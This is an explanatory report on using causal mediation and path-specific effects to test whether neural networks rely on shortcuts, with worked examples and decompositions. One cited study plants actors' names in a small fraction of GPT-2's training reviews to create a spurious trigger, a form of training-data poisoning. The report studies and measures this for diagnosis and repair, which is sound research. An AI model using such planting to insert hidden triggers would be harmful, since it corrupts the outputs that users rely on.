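# Path-Specific Causal Mediation as a Test of Shortcut Reliance in Neural Networks

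## What is a shortcut, and when does testing for one require looking at paths?

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into the parts that travel by different routes. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure and partly in some other way, and a mediation analysis estimates how much of the benefit comes through blood pressure. The commonly used definitions come from James Robins and Sander Greenland (1992) and Judea Pearl (2001). Around 2020, researchers began to apply them widely to neural networks, where the cause is a change in the input, the outcome is the resulting change in the output, and the routes run through the network's internal components. Researchers hope to learn, among other things, whether a network reaches its answers by the reasoning its designers intended or by a shortcut.

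A shortcut is a decision rule that succeeds on the usual data by relying on a cue other than what the task's designers want to test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its standard form. Its examples include an image classifier that recognises cows well on pasture but fails on cows at the beach, because it learned to detect grass. Language models also use shortcuts. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) lists several documented ones, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects, or changing a multiple-choice answer when the options are reordered.

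A film-review classifier will serve as the running example. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label reviews as positive or negative, after planting one actor's name in some of the positive training reviews and another's in some of the negative ones. The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the training set. The classifier was 84% accurate on positive test reviews with their original names. Swapping in the "negative" actor cut accuracy to 54%. Accuracy on negative reviews fell about as much with the "positive" actor, and the average drop was 33 percentage points. In this example, the cue is the actor's name, the content is the part of the review that expresses the writer's opinion, and the intended reasoning is whatever processing leads from that opinion to the label.

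Whether a rule is "intended" depends on what people want, so it can't be determined from the network alone. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In their training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. Their network used location. Most people would call shape the right answer, but all three rules fit the training images equally well, and the choice is, as the paper puts it, "in the eye of the beholder".

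Sometimes the human standard also sets how much correlation with a feature is acceptable. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, studied automatic markers of learners' spoken English and found that their scores correlated more strongly with features a candidate could exploit than the human reference would lead one to expect. Loose vocabulary adds to the difficulty. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that researchers often invoke "spurious correlations", the patterns in data that shortcuts rely on, without formally defining them.

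### Why accuracy hides a shortcut and a matched pair exposes it

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts have the same correlations. If stars sit in the same two corners in both, the location rule and the shape rule give the same answers and get the same score. A shortcut can even raise the score. In the film-review experiment, accuracy on positive reviews rose from 84% to 97% when they contained the name that went with positive reviews in training. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly poorly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and the hospitals differed in how common pneumonia was.

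A simple way to test for a shortcut is to look at examples where the cue and the content disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a low-compute screen of this kind for text classifiers. For each suspected cue, the screen collects the training examples that contain the cue but whose true label differs from the one the cue suggests. It then tests whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often on those examples than on a control group without the cue.

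Found examples are an imperfect test because they differ from ordinary ones in other ways too. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, encountered this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A well-known shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. They tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model got 94% right on pairs from the dataset it had trained on and 56% on a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge set relies on passive constructions and on adverbs like "probably", which are rare in the training data. The lower score may therefore reflect unfamiliar grammar as much as reliance on overlap, and it's hard to say how much each contributes.

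A matched pair gets rid of this ambiguity. Take one review, make a copy in which only the actor's name differs, and run the classifier on both. If $f$ is the classifier's output, $x$ the baseline input and $x'$ the altered one, then the total effect of the change is

$$TE = f(x') - f(x).$$

Everything downstream of the name is free to respond, and everything else about the review stays put.

Matton and colleagues work out what this difference should look like in an idealised case. They assume that the label shapes the text only through the content, that the cue may correlate with the label but is independent of the content once the label is fixed, and that the classifier has learned the training distribution perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the classifier's log-odds for "positive" are then a sum of two terms. One depends only on the content. The other depends only on the cue value $s$:

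$$\lambda(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{positive})}{P(s \mid \text{negative})}.$$

Subtracting the log-odds for the two members of a matched pair cancels the content term and leaves $\lambda(s') - \lambda(s)$. Suppose one name is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the baseline name is equally common in both. Swapping in the first name adds $\log 4$, about 1.39, to the log-odds of every review. A review at 50% moves to 80%, and one at 10% moves to 31%. One reason to measure the change in log-odds is that it is the same whatever the review's starting probability.

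Real classifiers don't satisfy these assumptions, so the shift varies from text to text. Matton and colleagues average it over a batch of test examples to estimate shortcut strength. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so the spread is worth checking too. The measurement also depends on the edit. Matton and colleagues have a language model rewrite only the parts of the text that express the cue, but if the rewrite also makes a review sound warmer, the shift will include an effect of the content.

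If an edit changes only the actor's name, its total effect on the sentiment label already measures reliance on the shortcut. The name should not influence the label by any route, so we want the sum over all routes, and dividing the effect among internal pathways would not improve the estimate. Path-specific methods are justified only when this simple test fails or measures something other than what we want to know.

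### When the total effect is not enough

The simple test does not work when the cue and the content cannot vary separately. *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models respond to the meaning of a question or to its wording. For example, in the question "What is 50 times 20?", blanking out the 50 changes the meaning, since the question no longer has an answer, but it also damages the sentence. If the model's output changes, the cause could be the change in meaning or the damage. The ideal comparison would be a sentence with the same damage that still contains the 50, but no such sentence exists.

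Han and colleagues therefore approximate the direct and indirect effects, the two parts into which mediation analysis splits a total effect. They take the proportion of answers that change when they remove the number and subtract the proportion that change when they blank out a neighbouring word instead, as in "What ___ 50 times 20?". This approximation is only as good as the resemblance between the two edited sentences. Editing the text can't isolate the effect of the meaning, but it can change the wording while keeping the meaning, so a total effect still measures sensitivity to wording.

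A different problem arises when the cue has both a legitimate and an illegitimate influence. Joshi and colleagues contrast the name of a film's director with the word "not". Changing the director's name should not change the sentiment of a review. But the word "not" matters when a sentence saying that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" is followed by "The differential will not grow". The second sentence contradicts the first, and anyone who understands them relies on the "not" to see the contradiction.

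They describe the contrast with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature took some other value, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without it would produce the label. The director's name scores low on both, while "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not" is taking a shortcut, yet deleting the word will change both that model's answer and a careful reader's. The total effect is large in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. We would like to separate the influence "not" has by modifying "grow" from the influence it has merely by being there.

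The same problem arose earlier in research on fairness. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the university rejected women more often than men because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They do not consider the effect of gender through choice of department unfair, but a criterion based on the whole effect of gender would still classify the decisions as unfair. They propose testing whether the decision would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different along the unfair pathways only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains how to construct that hypothetical decision by going through the variables in causal order, passing the altered value along the chosen paths and the original value along all the others.

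Someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable. People can debate this in the Berkeley example because "choice of department" is a variable with a clear meaning. A network's internal components are not labeled this way, so calling a path through the network legitimate requires evidence about what that path carries, and getting this evidence takes much of the effort.

Looking at paths is also useful when the total effect can be measured, because it can show where in the network the influence travels. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal might go through an internal representation of toxicity, or through superficial correlates such as the mention of a particular demographic group, and they expect the first kind of model to behave far more reliably in new situations. Knowing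 where the influence travels can also help with repair. Eshuijs and colleagues reduced the influence of the actors' names by switching off a few components. Locating the influence does not change the estimate of how strongly the output depends on the cue.

### The network as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct influence. Researchers usually have to guess the graph, but for a neural network, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the computation itself is the graph. Each intermediate quantity is a node, and arrows run from the quantities used in a calculation to its result. A mediator is any variable between input and output that carries part of the input's effect. It could be a single neuron, the output of a layer, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer).

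Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat a network as a deterministic causal model, meaning a set of variables, each with a function that fixes its value from the values of the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant. In practice, a researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites one activation with a chosen value, and computes the new output from there. The same input can be run with and without the intervention, whereas a medical researcher never sees the same patient both with and without the drug and has to estimate the missing outcome from other patients. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure and manipulate as precisely.

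However, as they also acknowledge, the known equations relate a very large number of numerical activations. The equations contain no variable called "actor's name" or "opinion of the film", so even someone who knew the arithmetic perfectly would not know from that alone which parts of it belong to the shortcut.

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the parts fit together. The model first breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer reads from this total and adds its own output to it. Attention heads, of which each layer has several, move information from one token's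 position to another's. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the stream after layer $l$ is

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \sum_h a^{l,h} + m^l,$$

where $a^{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $m^l$ that of the MLP layer. All parts of the model communicate through this one channel, and it is crowded: Elhage and colleagues reckon that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream has about a hundred times fewer dimensions than there are neurons before it. They suggest that layers can still keep different messages apart by writing them in different directions.

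The model converts the final vector into logits, one unnormalised score for each token in its vocabulary. The film-review classifier uses only the logits for the tokens that stand for "negative" and "positive". Subtracting one from the other gives the logit difference, which equals the log-odds when there are only two labels. Matton and colleagues measure shortcut strength on this scale. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit difference is (again leaving normalisation aside) a sum of contributions from the separate heads and MLP layers. These contributions include only what each component adds to the output directly. A head that reads the actor's name may also change what a dozen later components do, and tracing those effects requires intervention.

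The matched pair from the simple test also supplies two sets of activations that researchers can swap between runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that such swaps detect only what differs between the two inputs. For example, comparing a prompt about Angela Merkel's country with one about Joe Biden's finds components that distinguish the two people but misses any that register that the answer should be a country. In the film-review classifier, a pair that differs only in the actor's name can locate components that respond to the name. Components that respond only to the reviewer's opinion have the same activations in both runs, so finding them requires a second pair that keeps the name fixed and reverses the opinion.

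## How is a total effect divided into direct and indirect parts?

In the earlier example, the word "not" can push a model towards the answer "contradiction" through its meaning or merely by being present. Suppose one internal variable, $M$, carries the influence that depends on working out that the two sentences conflict, and all influence that bypasses $M$ is a shortcut. Let 0 stand for the baseline input, without "not", and 1 for the alternative, with it. $M$ takes the value $M(0)$ when the model runs on the baseline and $M(1)$ when it runs on the alternative.

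Comparing these two runs yields only the total effect, because both routes switch on together. To separate the routes, we need the output the model would produce if "not" were present but $M$ kept the value it has without "not". We write this output as $Y(1, M(0))$. More generally, $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output when the input is set to $a$ and the mediator is set to the value it would take under $a'$. When $a$ and $a'$ are the same, this is the ordinary output. Statisticians call $Y(a, M(a'))$ a nested counterfactual, because it contains one hypothetical inside another. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, credit the idea of dividing effects this way to Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*.

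"Direct" means only "not through $M$". In a real network, the direct route may include thousands of components, some of which compute legitimate features, so treating the whole route as the shortcut is a simplifying assumption. Path-specific effects allow a finer choice of routes.

### Fixing the mediator, or leaving it at its natural value

The easiest direct effect to define is the controlled direct effect, which compares the two inputs while the mediator stays at one chosen value $m$:

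$$CDE(m) = Y(1, m) - Y(0, m).$$

The answer can depend heavily on $m$. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. One patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works for him only with aspirin. The drug therefore helps him if his aspirin is fixed at a normal dose but does nothing if it is fixed at zero.

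The pure direct effect, which Pearl calls the natural direct effect, is calculated by holding each patient's aspirin intake at what it would be without the drug, rather than setting a single $m$ for everyone. For the patient just described that intake is zero, so the drug has no pure direct effect on him. Pearl argues that this quantity is of practical use because it shows whether the drug would still work if the manufacturer got rid of the headaches. Giving everyone the same dose of aspirin would not show this, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. For the language model, the matching question is whether "not" would still raise the score for "contradiction" if it could no longer influence $M$.

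Indirect effects are harder to define because the direct route has no variable that we can hold constant. Pearl solves this by keeping the input at baseline and giving the mediator the value it would have had under the alternative input. In the medical case, we withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug.

Pearl also applies these definitions to employment discrimination. He quotes a court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". This question concerns a pure direct effect, and again the direct route is the objectionable one.

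### Pure effects, total effects and the interaction

We can measure a route's contribution by switching it on while the other route is off, or by switching it off while the other is on. According to Steen and Vansteelandt, the words "pure" and "total" for the two results go back to Robins and Greenland. The four effects are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{pure direct:} \quad & PDE = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0)) \\
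\text{total direct:} \quad & TDE = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(1)) \\
\text{pure indirect:} \quad & PIE = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)) \\
\text{total indirect:} \quad & TIE = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)).
\end{aligned}
$$

For population data, each $Y$ is an average over people. Adding the pure direct effect to the total indirect effect gives the total effect $TE$, and so does adding the total direct effect to the pure indirect effect. The two pure effects usually fail to add up to it, and the remainder is the interaction:

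$$INT = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)).$$

VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, pointed out that what researchers often take to be the indirect effect contains both a pure indirect effect and this interaction. Separating them gives

$$TE = PDE + PIE + INT.$$

Steen and Vansteelandt write the same decomposition as an equation for the nested counterfactual, $\beta_0 + \beta_1 a + \beta_2 a' + \beta_3 a a'$, where $a$ switches the direct route and $a'$ switches the mediator. The coefficients $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction. Each switch has two settings, so the four coefficients can fit any four outputs exactly, and the equation requires no assumptions about how the system works.

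VanderWeele later split the pure direct effect as well. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* explains that this effect equals the controlled direct effect at some reference value $m^*$ plus a "reference interaction", which is zero when $m^*$ equals $M(0)$. If we disable a network component by setting its activation to zero, comparing the two inputs gives the controlled direct effect at $m^* = 0$, which may differ from the pure direct effect unless the component's baseline activation is also zero.

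### An example in which the shortcut's share is 1/6 or 4/6

Take an invented model whose log-odds for "contradiction", relative to the baseline input, are

$$Y = x + 2m + 3xm.$$

Here $x$ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is 1 if the model has detected a conflict and 0 otherwise. Adding "not" changes both from 0 to 1. The output is 0 when both are 0, 1 when only $x$ is 1 (the direct route), 2 when only $m$ is 1 (the mediator), and 6 when both are 1.

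The total effect is therefore 6, made up of a pure direct effect of 1, a pure indirect effect of 2 and an interaction of 3. The direct route is the shortcut. Its share of the total is 1/6 if we use the pure direct effect, which is the effect that would remain if $M$ stopped responding to "not". Its share is 4/6 if we use the total direct effect, $6 - 2 = 4$, which is how much the effect would fall if we removed the direct route and left $M$ working. Both measurements are correct, so whether the shortcut looks minor or dominant depends on the convention.

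The term "natural indirect effect" makes this ambiguity worse because papers use it for different quantities. Pearl holds the input at baseline, so his natural indirect effect is the pure indirect effect, here 2. Steen and Vansteelandt hold the input at the alternative, so theirs is the total indirect effect, here 5. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), a study of interactions inside transformers, also uses the term for the total indirect effect and explains the discrepancy in a footnote. The rest of this report uses the unambiguous terms "pure" and "total" instead of "natural", even when discussing papers that use "natural".

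The choice of baseline has the same consequences as the choice between pure and total effects. Suppose we start with "not" in the sentence and delete it. The pure direct effect of the deletion is $Y(0, M(1)) - Y(1, M(1)) = 2 - 6 = -4$, which is the total direct effect of the addition with its sign reversed. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its pure indirect effect minus the pure direct effect of the reverse change, which here is $2 - (-4) = 6$.

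Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, give an example in which the split depends on the choice of baseline. Smoking raises blood pressure, and heart disease depends on the product of the two. If we divide the total effect into a pure direct and a total indirect part, the harm from smoking more comes entirely through blood pressure, while the benefit of smoking less is entirely direct. The two comparisons differ only in that the baseline and the alternative are swapped. A statement like "80% of the effect goes through this component" therefore means little unless we know which input was the baseline.

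All these disagreements disappear when there is no interaction. Researchers have traditionally estimated an indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, or by multiplying the cause's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* constructs a case with no confounding and no synergy between the two causes. The total effect is a risk difference of 0.5646 and the direct effect is 0.3793, so subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0.1853. Multiplication gives the same result ($0.6036 \times 0.3070$). But in the model with the $3xm$ term, subtraction gives 5 or 2 depending on which direct effect we subtract, and multiplication is also ambiguous because the mediator's effect is 2 without "not" and 5 with it.

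### When either route is enough, or neither is

Now let the output be $Y = \max(x, m)$, so either route alone produces the full output and adding the other changes nothing. The total effect is 1, both pure effects are 1, and the interaction is $-1$. The total direct and total indirect effects are both zero. A researcher who removes one route at a time will therefore assign each route, including the shortcut, 0% of the total effect, while one who adds one route at a time will assign each 100%.

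The opposite case is $Y = xm$, where neither route does anything alone. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect without the other, so both pure effects are zero and the whole benefit is interaction.

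| Output rule | Total effect | Pure direct | Pure indirect | Interaction | Total direct | Total indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x + 2m + 3xm$ | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| $\max(x, m)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $xm$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Which effect to use in a shortcut test depends on what we want to know. Suppose a model follows the $\max$ rule, and we give it a sentence in which "not" appears but creates no conflict. The shortcut alone makes the model wrongly answer "contradiction". The pure direct effect predicts this failure, but the total direct effect is zero and doesn't reveal it. If we instead want to know how many answers on ordinary examples would change if we removed the shortcut, we should use the total direct effect, which correctly gives zero. I'd be wary of using a single percentage to answer both questions.

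The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose each route adds $\log 4$ to a classifier's log-odds whether or not the other is active, so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. Starting from a probability of 50%, either route alone raises it to 80%, and both together raise it to about 94%. In percentage points, each route adds 30 alone but the two together add only about 44, so the interaction is about $-16$. A claim that two routes are independent therefore needs to specify the scale.

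### What it takes to estimate these effects in a population

So far we have assumed that all four outputs are known, but in medicine we can observe only two of them. We observe $Y(1, M(1))$ in patients who take the drug and $Y(0, M(0))$ in patients who don't, but we never observe $Y(1, M(0))$ or $Y(0, M(1))$. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant is exposed in one period and unexposed in another, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. When the exposure and the intermediate variable interact to cause disease, the trial cannot separate them even if it also randomises an intervention that blocks the intermediate's effects. Such a trial can still estimate how much of the disease caused by the exposure we could prevent by controlling the intermediate, which may be more useful to a doctor.

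Pearl found conditions under which the population average of $Y(a, M(a'))$ can nevertheless be computed from data. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions that suffice. Let $A$ be the exposure and $C$ a set of measured background variables, and read $\perp$ as "is independent of":

- $Y(a,m) \perp A \mid C$: within groups that share the same $C$, no hidden factor influences both exposure and outcome.
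- $Y(a,m) \perp M \mid A, C$: no hidden factor influences both mediator and outcome.
- $M(a) \perp A \mid C$: no hidden factor influences both exposure and mediator.
- $Y(a,m) \perp M(a') \mid C$: the outcome a person would have under $a$ and $m$ is unrelated to the mediator value the same person would have under $a'$.

Leaving out $C$ for simplicity, these assumptions give

$$E[Y(a, M(a'))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid a, m]\, P(m \mid a').$$

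In words, we take the average outcome at each level of the mediator among people with exposure $a$, and weight it by how common that level is among people with exposure $a'$. Randomising the exposure rules out hidden factors that affect exposure, and randomising the mediator as well rules out those that link mediator and outcome. Randomisation cannot guarantee the last assumption on the list, cross-world independence, because it relates the mediator value a person would have under one exposure to the outcome that person would have under another, and no one can be observed under both.

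In an invented version of the aspirin case, half of the patients would take aspirin during an illness if untreated, and all of them would if treated. Nobody recovers without both the drug and aspirin, and the two together cure half of the patients. The pure direct effect is the proportion who would recover if they got the drug but kept the aspirin habits they would have had without it. This proportion is 1/2 if the curable patients are exactly those who would have taken aspirin anyway, and zero if they are exactly the other half. The formula gives 1/4, which is correct if curability and aspirin habits are unrelated. Trials that assign the drug, aspirin or both would produce identical results in all three populations, so they can't show which value is correct.

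Robins and Richardson (2010) press this objection in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. They construct a case in which the standard structural-equation model, the one Pearl uses, gives the wrong pure direct effect, yet no experiment on the model's variables could reveal the error. Steen and Vansteelandt add that practitioners can easily overlook the assumption, because it follows automatically from writing down structural equations with independent error terms. Without the assumption, the data still put bounds on the pure direct effect. In the aspirin example it must lie between 0 and 1/2, and Robins and Richardson find that such bounds can be quite informative.

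Robins and Richardson themselves resist the strict view that an effect is unscientific if no experiment can check it. Many experiments that would test ordinary causal claims are unethical or infeasible, and those that are run rest on untestable assumptions, such as that the intervention changes only its target. Pearl replied to the objection by describing a scenario in which a real trial would measure the pure direct effect. Robins and Richardson showed that the scenario tacitly adds variables to the causal graph, and that experimenting on those variables makes the effect measurable. For a drug, this could mean treating the ingredient that fights the disease and the ingredient that causes headaches as separate exposures, and giving patients only one of them. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) develops this way of restating direct effects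 as interventions. It seems to me the most satisfactory answer to the objection, but it works only where someone can identify the separate components of the exposure.

### Why a network removes this difficulty but keeps the interaction

With a trained network, we can compute the missing outputs. We run the model without "not" and save $M(0)$, then run it with "not" and save $M(1)$. A third run, with "not" but with the mediator overwritten by $M(0)$, gives $Y(1, M(0))$. A fourth run, without "not" but with the mediator overwritten by $M(1)$, gives $Y(0, M(1))$. Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtain all three parts of the decomposition from these four runs. Researchers call the overwriting step patching.

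We don't need to assume cross-world independence here, because we can compute the hybrid output for each input pair and average the results over a test set. Epidemiologists need the assumption because they have to combine two separately observed distributions without knowing which mediator value goes with which outcome. Hidden confounding isn't a concern either, since we set both the input and the mediator. If the model samples its answers, we can measure the log-odds before sampling. The result still depends on which input pairs we test.

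None of this helps us divide the interaction. In the model with output $x + 2m + 3xm$, we know all four outputs exactly, but we can't use further runs to determine whether the 3 belongs to the shortcut or to the intended reasoning, because it arises from each route's effect depending on the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues expect interactions to be widespread in transformers, whose later layers combine the two routes nonlinearly.

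Kawakami and Tian propose dividing the interaction by moving the input from baseline to alternative in infinitesimal steps and adding up the direct and indirect contributions along the way. If $m$ rises in step with $x$, their rule assigns 2.5 of the 6 units to the direct route and 3.5 to the mediator, splitting the interaction evenly. This is an improvement because the shares no longer change when we swap baseline and alternative. But the rule needs an input that can change gradually, which excludes changes such as adding the word "not" to a sentence. Even for inputs that can change gradually, an even split is a reasonable convention that doesn't show which route the model relies on.

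I think it is better to report the interaction separately. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that medical researchers too often treat it as a nuisance when it can be informative. For shortcuts, the value of $-1$ in the $\max$ model means that the shortcut and the intended reasoning are substitutes, so the model would still answer well on ordinary data if either one were removed. The value of $+1$ in the $xm$ model means that the answer needs both, so removing the shortcut to repair the model would also remove the correct answers.

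## What changes when there are several mediators?

With one mediator $M$, the total effect is split into a part that passes through $M$ and a direct part that bypasses it. This is too coarse for the example of "not". A model might first register that the word is present. That signal could raise the score for "contradiction" directly, which is the shortcut, and it could also feed the computation that checks whether the two sentences conflict, which is the intended reasoning. If $M$ is the variable that registers the word, both influences pass through it and are counted as one effect.

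Let $M_1$ be the variable that registers "not" and $M_2$ the variable that measures conflict between the sentences. $M_1$ comes earlier in the network, so it can affect $M_2$ but not the other way round. A change in the input $x$ can then reach the output $Y$ along four paths:

- $x \to Y$, through neither mediator
- $x \to M_1 \to Y$, through $M_1$ alone (the shortcut)
- $x \to M_2 \to Y$, through $M_2$ alone
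- $x \to M_1 \to M_2 \to Y$, through both

A path-specific effect is the effect that travels along a chosen set of paths while all the other paths stay at their baseline values.

### Defining the effect of a chosen path

The standard definition uses the causal graph. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, start by marking the arrows that should carry the effect. The marked arrows form the effect subgraph, $g$. Each variable then has two groups of inputs, those that arrive along marked arrows, $pa(g)$, and the rest, $pa(\bar g)$. If $f$ is the function that computes the variable and $u$ stands for background factors, they replace $f$ with

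$$f_g(pa(g), u) = f(pa(g),\, pa(\bar g)^*,\, u),$$

where the star means that these inputs keep the values they have in the baseline run. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the input change in this modified model.

To isolate the path through $M_1$ alone, we mark the arrows $x \to M_1$ and $M_1 \to Y$. Changing the input from 0 to 1 then changes $M_1$ to $M_1(1)$. Neither arrow into $M_2$ is marked, so $M_2$ stays at its baseline value. The output is therefore computed from the baseline input, the new $M_1$ and the baseline $M_2$, which is written as the nested counterfactual $Y(0, M_1(1), M_2(0, M_1(0)))$. The effect of the path is this output minus the baseline output.

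Every combination of the four paths has a counterfactual of this kind. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, write the general form as

$$Y(a,\, M_1(a'),\, M_2(a'', M_1(a'''))).$$

The four arguments $a$, $a'$, $a''$ and $a'''$ are separate switches for the direct path, the path through $M_1$ alone, the path through $M_2$ alone and the path through both. Each can be 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible outputs.

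With two mediators, each path has an arrow that no other path uses, so we can select any set of paths by marking arrows. With three mediators, every arrow on the longest path, $x \to M_1 \to M_2 \to M_3 \to Y$, also belongs to some shorter path, so we can't remove an arrow to block the longest path without also blocking a shorter one. Steen and Vansteelandt use a notation that avoids this limit by setting the exposure separately for each path instead of each arrow.

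### Why the order of the paths matters

Take an invented model with $M_1 = x$, $M_2 = x + M_1$ and $Y = x + M_1 + M_2 + 2M_1M_2$. The product term means that a sign of conflict raises the score more when the model has also registered "not". Now give each path a switch: $p_0$ for the direct path, $p_1$ for the path through $M_1$ alone, $p_2$ for the path through $M_2$ alone, and $p_{12}$ for the path through both. $M_1$ equals $p_1$ where it feeds $Y$ directly and $p_{12}$ where it feeds $M_2$. This gives $M_2 = p_2 + p_{12}$ and

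$$Y = p_0 + p_1 + (p_2 + p_{12}) + 2p_1(p_2 + p_{12}).$$

The output is 0 with all switches off and $1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8$ with all of them on, so the total effect is 8.

How much of this comes through the shortcut, $p_1$, depends on which other paths are already on. If we switch $p_1$ on first, the output rises from 0 to 1. If we switch it on last, the output rises from 3 to 8, an increase of 5. If exactly one of $p_2$ and $p_{12}$ is already on, the increase is 3. The shortcut's share is therefore 1/8, 3/8 or 5/8. This is again the choice between pure and total effects, but now with intermediate versions.

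Daniel and colleagues count eight versions of each path's effect, one for each setting of the other three switches, which makes 32 across the four paths. Choosing one version for each path gives $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible sums. Only 24 of these are guaranteed to equal the total effect, one for each of the $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$ orders in which we can switch on the four paths.

With $n$ mediators, each of which can affect all the later ones, there are $2^n$ paths and $(2^n)!$ ways to order them. Three mediators have 8 paths and 40,320 orders, and four have 16 paths and about 21 trillion orders. Neural networks have far more paths. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and in each layer a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them. It can then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths, even if we ignore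 the different token positions.

Measuring each path on its own, with all the others off, avoids choosing an order but leaves out the interactions between paths. In the invented model, each path then contributes 1, so the sum is 4, while the total effect is 8. Daniel and colleagues mention earlier work that reported each path's effect as a proportion of such a sum. That method would assign 25% to the shortcut and to every other path, but the percentages would describe only half of the total effect.

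The order matters only when paths interact. Daniel and colleagues studied heavy drinking and blood pressure in 1,275 men from Izhevsk, Russia, with body mass index as the first mediator and GGT, a liver enzyme, as the second. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.63 mmHg (95% confidence interval 3.89 to 11.37). They found only weak evidence of interactions, and their estimates of the effect through GGT alone all fell between 2.85 and 3.10 mmHg. The choice of order made little difference, but they had to estimate the different versions to find that out.

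### What averaging over orders settles

One way to get a single number is to average a path's contribution over all 24 orders. Daniel and colleagues call the result a summary effect. A path comes first in six of the orders and last in six others, so those two versions get a weight of 1/4 each. The six intermediate versions get 1/12 each. For the shortcut in the invented model, the calculation is

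$$\tfrac14(1 + 5) + \tfrac1{12}(1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5) = 3.$$

They also suggest reporting how much a path's effect varies around this average, using the same weights.

| Path | Effect if first | Effect if last | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ($p_0$) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Through $M_1$ alone ($p_1$) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Through $M_2$ alone ($p_2$) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Through both ($p_{12}$) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
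| Sum of effects | 4 | 12 | 8 | |

Averaging is useful because the four averages add up to the total effect and don't depend on which order a researcher prefers. Game theorists use the same rule, called the Shapley value, to divide a group's winnings among its members.

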